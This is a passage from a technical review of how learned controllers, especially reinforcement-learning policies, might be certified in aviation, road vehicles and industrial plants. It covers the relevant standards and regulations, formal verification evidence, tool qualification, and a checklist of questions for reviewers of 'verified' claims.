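According to the same post, Issue 03 deals with the missing traceability by having the developer specify the *operational design domain*, the exact conditions the model is meant for, and show that the model operates within them. EASA calls this a "proxy" for tracing each output to a requirement, but it is a much weaker link, because a controller can stay within its declared conditions and still choose the wrong action. The input region X of a verified property could be stated in the same terms, which would make it easier to see how much of the domain the proofs cover.

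Issue 03 also introduces credit for a net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level can fall by one. The reduction never applies to the most catastrophic failures, and a board at EASA would decide each case.

None of this is in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07, or a second proposal that will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

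### The industry standard ED-324

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software, so that American and European regulators can accept the same evidence. It introduces the *machine learning constituent*, a unit that contains one or more models and the data processing they need. This unit sits between the system and its individual software and hardware items. ARP4754B still applies to the system and DO-178C to the software items, while the new standard covers the model's data, training and verification.

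The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that no longer learn once in service. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that the hazard assessment is still compulsory and that developers cannot use the standard if it gives a level above C. The ACAS Xu networks would meet the training requirement because they learned from a table of scores, but they would qualify only if an error in their advice were classed as no worse than "major". A second issue would cover reinforcement learning.

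A developer could try to get round the restriction by training a second network to imitate the policy, as Dey and colleagues did to obtain smaller networks. The second network learns from labelled examples, so its training is supervised. But the labels come from the first policy, and the developer would have to show that they are correct. Unless each label can be checked independently, the developer still faces the original problem.

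The schedule has slipped. The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report, targeted for 30 June 2027, will only identify what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning systems, so the guidance itself will probably take longer.

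### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no general rules for machine learning. It wants to learn from individual projects first. An applicant describes the network, its training and its test results, and agrees with the FAA on what evidence will show compliance. The FAA records the agreement in an *issue paper*.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function as an early example. A small network replaces a slow algorithm that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, and the FAA held the network to the usual requirements. Being at level D still helped a great deal, because DO-178C does not require low-level requirements or structural coverage at that level, and those are the demands that suit a network least. The project is therefore weak evidence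 that the same approach would work for a flight controller at level A or B.

The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Initial approvals will focus on learned AI, which includes reinforcement learning policies whose weights no longer change.

The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements about six characteristics of the model and to show that the deployed system meets them. Three of these are difficult for reinforcement learning: precision (how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data), expected error (an estimate of how far off predictions will be) and data completeness (whether the data cover all valid inputs). Precision and expected error require known correct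 outputs, which a policy usually lacks. The other three are behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the level of confidence in the output. Verification can address behaviour and sensitivity without labels, so the FAA's emphasis on the finished model suits proofs better than a standard that mainly examines the development process.

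The table summarises the position in early December 2026.

| Document or route | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance since March 2024 | Not yet addressed |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September | Planned for a later extension |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Included |
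| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | Excluded |
| Gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target 30 June 2027 | Its subject |
| FAA issue papers | Available now, case by case | No general exclusion |

### Road vehicles and industrial plants

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. It rates each hazard by severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by how easily the driver can keep control. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, where D, unlike in aviation, is the strictest. Sudden full braking on a motorway would probably rate D, because it could kill, motorway driving is common and other drivers may be unable to react. Level D limits random hardware failures to fewer than one per 100 million hours. As in aviation, this limit does not apply to software.

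ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. A network that brakes for a shadow is running as built, but its decision is wrong. Most failures that verifiers find are of this kind. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and the aim is to leave as few unknown hazardous scenarios as possible. A verifier can help find these because it covers a whole region of inputs, including situations that no tester thought of.

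ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards for vehicles that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. It applies to safety-related vehicle systems that use AI, regardless of the training method, so reinforcement learning is not excluded. Much of it concerns data sets, however, so a developer would have to work out what evidence would be equivalent for a simulator and a reward.

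The basic standard for industrial plants is IEC 61508, which defines four *safety integrity levels*. At the highest, level 4, a safety function in continuous use may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, which it does not recommend above level 1. That entry gives little guidance on a neural network that controls a plant in normal operation.

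ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives more guidance on using AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. Developers can reach an acceptable level of safety for the second with additional methods, but no known methods are enough for the third. A small verified network might be in the second class, while a large one that nobody can analyse might be in the third. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO 22440, was still in draft in June 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

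### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. These duties apply whatever the training method, including reinforcement learning.

An amending law postponed the deadlines and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new start dates for the duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so a learned controller that protects a power grid could have the 2027 deadline, while one that protects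 a lift could have the 2028 deadline.

Aircraft and road vehicles are in Annex I too, but most of the Act's requirements do not apply to them directly. Instead, EU lawmakers must take those requirements into account when writing rules for these products. Article 108 sets this obligation for civil aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. For a learned flight controller, the most important date is therefore when EASA's own rules take effect. The first version of those rules will not cover reinforcement learning unless EASA widens the proposal before adopting it.

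## Turning verification results into certification evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on supervised networks, defines evidence as a product of the development process together with checkable statements of fact that help to show that the system meets its requirements. A "proved" verdict therefore counts as certification evidence only if the engineer also states which requirement the property supports, which inputs the proof covers and what it assumes. An *assurance case* combines such statements into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

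### One proof in an approval file

Boeing's collision avoidance network was trained with reinforcement learning to steer an aircraft around another one, the intruder, and then back to its course. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons each, and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. Training penalised the network for letting the aircraft come within 2,000 metres of the intruder. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises an analysis of this network that Cofer and two colleagues carried out with the verifier Marabou.

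They checked six encounters in which the right response seemed obvious, such as turning when an intruder approaches head-on. Only one property held: the aircraft always turns away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away that is flying in the same direction. The table shows how this proof might appear in an approval file.

| Item | What the proof provides | What the applicant still has to show |
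|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Support for "stay at least 2,000 metres from other aircraft" | That turning away is enough to keep this distance |
| Property | The direction of the turn | A minimum turn rate |
| Share of the operating domain | 0% by volume (see below) | Proofs for other positions, headings and goal angles |
| Sensor readings | Nothing; the proof assumes they are exact | The effect of errors and delays |
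| Aircraft motion | Nothing; the property covers one decision | Closed-loop analysis, and simulation of whole encounters, including the five types that failed |
| Flight software | Nothing; the proof covers the network file | Tests on the flight computer |
| Operation | Limits within which the proof holds | A monitor that detects other inputs, and a safe response to them |

The share is 0% because the verifier, Marabou, accepts only linear constraints. Three of the inputs are the aircraft's distance from its planned route, d_v, its distance from the starting point, d_i, and the angle to its goal, β. They satisfy the nonlinear equation d_v = d_i sin β, so the team fixed β at a single value in each analysis, which made the equation linear. A region with one input fixed has no volume, and a real aircraft will almost never be at exactly that angle.

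An engineer could fix this by splitting the range of β into narrow intervals. If β lies between a and b, both between 0 and 90 degrees, then d_i sin a ≤ d_v ≤ d_i sin b, which is linear for fixed a and b. The resulting region includes some impossible inputs, but a proof over that region would still cover all the possible ones.

Even then, the property would apply to only about one encounter in 600 if intruders appeared evenly across a 20 by 20 kilometre square centred on the aircraft, with random headings. About 5.9% of them would be within 2,750 metres, and 2.8% of those would be flying within 5 degrees of the aircraft's own heading.

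The team also examined the 2,000-metre requirement directly. They placed an intruder at exactly that distance, flying at the same speed, and looked for cases where the network lets the distance shrink over the next second although a permitted turn would have prevented it. Let ψ be the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, with right positive. For an intruder on the right, the distance shrinks, to a close approximation, when the aircraft's turn during that second is greater than ψ. If ψ is −2 degrees, the courses converge and the aircraft has to turn left by at least 2 degrees to keep the distance from shrinking. Marabou found failures at every intruder angle the team tried. Cofer lists the aircraft's failure to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance as unintended behaviour.

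The failures don't necessarily contradict the proved property, which doesn't cover how sharply the aircraft turns. With ψ at −2 degrees, a left turn of 1 degree points the aircraft away from the intruder but still lets the distance shrink. The failures are also mild at first. Even at the top speed of 70 metres per second, the two aircraft approach each other at no more than about 7 metres per second in these cases, so the network may have time to correct its course. The network still breaks the requirement, probably because training rarely reached such states. It had already flown successfully in a controlled test with two light aircraft, which shows that such tests can miss failures in rare situations.

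Closed-loop proofs can fill the "aircraft motion" row, but they add assumptions. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved similar networks safe for aircraft whose motion stays within stated bounds, and found that looser bounds can allow unsafe encounters. The approval file would have to list those bounds as operating limits. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) reports closed-loop proofs for every scenario it proposes, but the proofs involve only five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the ones for two aircraft at the same altitude. Bak and Tran had found possible collisions with networks of the same family, so a reviewer needs to see which starting positions each analysis covers.

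### ForMuLA: a regulator and a manufacturer try formal methods

In their 2023 project ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace tested whether formal methods could provide certification evidence. They used a deep network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. The network is not a controller and was not trained with reinforcement learning.

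EASA and Collins Aerospace report that formal methods can help meet EASA's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Stability means that small disturbances to the input cause only small changes in the output. Cofer uses "robustness" to mean acceptable behaviour near the edges of the operating domain. The project also checked monotonicity, which means roughly that the predicted life must not increase as signs of wear grow. It used statistical methods, not proofs, to assess data quality.

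To cope with the network's size, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each property of the whole input domain with a set of local properties around the test data points. They then combined abstract interpretation with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. They left for later work the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global one.

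Local proofs give stronger certification evidence than tests at the same points, but it is still necessary to show that the points represent the domain. A box that spans 10% of each input's range covers a hundred-thousandth of a domain with five inputs, so even 1,000 non-overlapping boxes would cover only 1%. The bearing network reads a window of past measurements, so boxes of this kind would cover a far smaller share of its domain.

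EASA and Collins Aerospace name scalability as the main open challenge, especially for models with many inputs. EASA's MLEAP research project, launched in 2022, studied how to judge whether data represent the domain, with ACAS Xu among its test cases. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative data are. None of the methods the consortium tried could isolate any of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation.

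### AMLAS-RL: building the argument around a policy

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building assurance cases for supervised networks. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that receives 48 range readings describing its goal, an obstacle and several unsafe zones, and sets the speeds of two wheels.

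| Stage | Work in the vehicle example | Change from supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Derive safety requirements from the mission and its hazards | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Adopt them unchanged, because the policy has full control | They concern whole sequences of actions |
| 3. Data management | Choose a simulator and plan the training, internal tests and independent verification | These plans replace the data sets |
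| 4. Model learning | Train the policy and run the internal tests | The development log has to include the reward |
| 5. Model verification | A separate team tests the policy | The tests should look for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole delivery mission (not reached) | The error log has to record sequences of states |

Stage 3 changes the most. In supervised learning, developers check that a data set is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In reinforcement learning, the simulator produces the data, so it has to reproduce the real vehicle's motion and cover its operating conditions. The training plan has to ensure that the policy explores enough of those conditions. The developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

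To meet its three safety requirements, the vehicle must have at least a 60% probability of reaching the goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 10% probability of colliding.

| Evidence | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 internal trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 independent trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
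| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy meets its requirements in general but fails the first two near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to stage 3. The targeted trials therefore served their purpose, but the rest of the evidence is weaker than they suggest. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials shows only that the true rate is at least 57.2%, with 95% confidence. Establishing a true rate of at least 60% from the same measured rate would take about 10,000 trials. The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps, but the table gives averages, and many missions could exceed the limit even with an average of 15.5. The figures also contain a small error, since 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions.

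The model checking also rests on simulation, although it looks like formal proof. The team estimated the transition probabilities of a simplified Markov model from 5,000 runs, then used the tool PRISM to calculate with those estimates. As printed, the formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding, so they require the vehicle to collide at least 60% of the time and reach its goal at most 10% of the time. The results suggest that the team ran the right formulas, but any certification file should include an independent check of each formula against its requirement.

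None of this evidence is a proof about the network. Stage 5 would be the natural place for one, where the verification team could try to prove, for example, that the policy never drives both wheels forward when the obstacle is directly ahead and very close.

### The Delft proposal: more evidence for more dangerous uses

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose requirements specific to reinforcement learning. They assign each application a level from A to D, based on the worst foreseeable consequence and on how much authority the policy has compared with its human user. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table lists some of these requirements.

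| Level | Worst consequence | Training environment | Evidence about actions | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | Applicant declares it a fair representation | No forbidden actions in the most common states | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | Major | Proven to have "a good degree of similarity" to real operation | Also covers sequences of actions | Extensive robustness tests |
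| B | Hazardous | Main sources of uncertainty tested | Also no temporary "bad" states | Retraining needs new certification |
| A | Catastrophic | Real but safe operation, or a high-fidelity simulator | Also safeguards and contingency plans | Any change needs new certification |

The proposal covers matters that standards for supervised learning omit, such as whether the simulated aircraft turns and accelerates like the real one. It also asks applicants to submit the weights, training settings and simulator software, which would let a reviewer repeat a verification run. But it does not quantify terms such as "fair representation", so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same submission.

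For deep networks at levels A and B, Ribeiro and colleagues would limit the policy to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. Taken literally, this rule excludes almost any network with continuous inputs, because exact states rarely recur. Even five inputs with 100 values each have ten billion combinations. Controllers that choose one action per cell could satisfy the rule if the applicant tests every cell. For other networks, a proof over a region could replace testing every state in it, but proof is not in any of the requirement tables. Including it would make the strictest levels more achievable without weakening them.

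### Can the authority trust the verifier?

DO-330, the standard on software tools, requires *tool qualification* when an applicant relies on a tool's output without checking it in another way. A verifier can miss an error in the aircraft's software but cannot introduce one. If it only automates a check, the lowest of five qualification levels is enough, and the applicant has to define what the tool must do in the project and test that it does so. If the applicant also uses its verdicts to drop other verification work, the tool needs the next level up for software at levels A and B, which also covers how the tool's developers built it. Research verifiers are poorly prepared for qualification because they change often, depend on large numerical libraries and, as the competition results showed, sometimes give wrong verdicts.

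Rounding errors can cause wrong verdicts. A sum of n products in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can be off by about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. If a verifier adds 50 products of size 1, the error can reach about 0.00015, so a computed margin of 0.0001 doesn't prove that the property holds. A sound implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or subtracts an allowance for the largest possible error. Both methods make the bounds slightly looser. Standard matrix routines on graphics processors round to the nearest number, so fast verifiers that use them need the allowance.

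A *proof certificate* removes the need to trust the verifier. The verifier records a proof of its result, and a much smaller program checks the proof using exact fractions. For ReLU networks, the check uses Farkas' lemma, by which if a set of linear constraints Ax ≤ b has no solution, there are non-negative multipliers y for which yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.1.

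The steering network from earlier shows how this works. Its score L never reaches 2.6, and the verifier proves this by splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then L = 2x₁ + 0.5. A counterexample would need x₁ ≤ 1 and −2x₁ ≤ −2.1. Twice the first plus the second gives 0 ≤ −0.1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then L = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. A counterexample would need x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.1. Their sum also gives 0 ≤ −0.1.

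The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each formula follows from the network, and that the sums are right. How the verifier found the multipliers does not matter, so the applicant could qualify the checker alone. Marabou can produce such certificates. The drawback is size, because a proof with a million cases needs a million sets of multipliers. The certificate also concerns the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not show that the flight software behaves the same way.

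### Does the proof still hold for the deployed code?

Between verification and flight, engineers convert the network to another format, compile it and sometimes *quantise* it (store its numbers with fewer digits). Even the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0.

A proof still holds after such changes if its margin is large enough. Suppose one score exceeds another by at least m throughout a region. If the deployed code changes each score by at most ε, the order stays the same as long as m > 2ε. In the steering example, L − R is h₂ + 0.5. Suppose quantisation changes the weight of h₁ from 1 to 0.98 in L and to 1.01 in R. The margin becomes h₂ + 0.5 − 0.03h₁. Since h₁ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.44, so the controller still steers left.

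Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, develop this idea for test results. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, and their method follows the draft ED-324 standard. If the original model meets an error limit R with some room g to spare, they calculate how far the deployed model's outputs may differ before it could break the limit. They also define four levels of detail for describing a model:

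- The mathematical formulas alone.
- The formulas with the number format, such as 32-bit or 8-bit.
- The exact order of every operation.
- The assignment of operations to hardware, which aims for identical results down to the last bit.

A more detailed description allows a closer match but takes more work and is tied to particular equipment. In their industrial tests, Valot and colleagues found that deployed models could keep the required properties even at reduced precision.

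One of their printed formulas, the margin needed for mean squared error, can give too small a value. The formula is ε² + 2ε|bias|, where the bias is the average error. Suppose a model has errors of +1 and −1 on two inputs, so the bias is zero. If deployment pushes each output ε = 0.1 further from the correct value, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. Replacing |bias| with the mean absolute error gives the correct rise of 0.21.

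Their method also measures ε on a finite data set, so it preserves test results but not a proof over a region. To preserve the proof, the engineer needs a bound on ε for every input in the region. A rounding analysis can provide one for compiled code. For a quantised network, the engineer can verify the quantised version directly, or analyse it together with the original to bound the difference between their outputs.

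Work from 2025 and 2026 has done the most to narrow this gap between model and code. VNN-LIB 2.0 also helps by making a property's arithmetic explicit. Neither addresses the qualification of the verifier.

### Credit for proof, or safety by architecture?

One view is that formal proof should replace some testing, as it already can for ordinary software under DO-333 and its European edition, EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012). Cofer argues that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be approved even at level A, the strictest, if the applicant follows a full learning assurance process and rules out unintended behaviour by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer does not think complex networks, such as those that take images as input, can meet these conditions yet.

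Proof could also replace statistical estimates of how well a model generalises. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents a method from Collins Aerospace that gives mathematical guarantees instead of confidence levels. One way to get such a guarantee is to bound how fast the network's output and the correct output can change. Suppose test points lie 0.1 apart, the network's output changes by at most 3 per unit of input, and the correct output changes by at most 2. Any input between two test points is within 0.05 of one of them, so if the error at every test point is at most 0.05, the error in between is at most 0.05 + (3 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.30. The argument needs a correct output to compare with, which a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually lacks.

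The other view is that approval will depend on the system around the network. Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety nets, which store the right answer wherever the network is wrong, meet EASA's objectives on generalisation and requirements-based verification by construction. That guarantee holds only at grid points, and they built the store from the network's outputs on a workstation. A different processor could round a near-tie differently, making the network wrong at a grid point that is not in the store. The applicant should therefore compare the network's outputs with the right answers again on the flight computer. At one millisecond per point, checking about 39 million points would take about 11 hours.

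Runtime assurance is more general because it needs no table of correct answers. Cofer describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which a monitor predicted the results of the network's plan and a backup plan, then chose between them. The tests included a deliberately defective network, so they are good evidence that the monitor can catch a bad planner, but the monitor's prediction of where the intruder will go remains an assumption.

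The two approaches work well together, and the earlier, box-based version of the safety net combined them. According to Christensen and colleagues, the system stored the reference table's answers for any of its 304,000 boxes where verifiers could not prove that the network agreed with the table. When a verifier could not decide, the system therefore needed some extra memory but was no less safe. A later paper turned this design into a full certification argument.

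For small networks with a complete specification, there is a strong case for accepting proofs as certification evidence, because a proof covers inputs that tests can only sample. For most reinforcement learning policies, there is currently a stronger case for relying on an architecture with a guard. Nobody has a complete list of properties for these policies, but a guard can enforce the system's main safety requirement even in situations that no property describes. Proof is still essential in such an architecture, but it is most valuable for the guard, which is usually simpler than the policy and more clearly specified.

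### Questions for a reviewer

Anyone who has to judge a claim that a policy is "verified" can start with these questions:

1. **Is the verified network the one in the machine?** Ask for checksums of both files and a list of every conversion between them.
2. **Who compared the formula with the requirement?** It should be someone other than its author, and they should have run it on inputs with known verdicts.
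3. **How much of the operating domain do the proofs cover?** Ask for the share by volume and the share of recorded states, and check whether the analysis fixed any input at a single value.
4. **What happened to the other properties?** A file that listed only the successful proof for Boeing's network would hide five failed encounters.
5. **Does the proof cover one decision or a whole run?** For a run, ask for the number of steps, the starting states, the plant model and the disturbances.
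6. **How large is the margin?** It should exceed the combined effect of rounding in the verifier and changes in the deployed code. Sensor errors need their own allowance unless the input region already includes them.
7. **Why should anyone trust the tool?** Good answers include qualification for this use, a checked proof certificate, or agreement between two tools that work in different ways.
8. **Which results are statistical?** Ask for the number of independent runs, the confidence limits and the way the team chose the starting states.
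9. **Which tests does the proof replace?** The applicant should name them and explain why the proof covers everything they would have checked.
10. **What does the machine do outside the proved region?** If a monitor hands over to a backup, ask for the evidence that both work.
11. **Which changes would make the proof invalid?** The list should include retraining, a new sensor, a different compiler and any extension of the operating domain.
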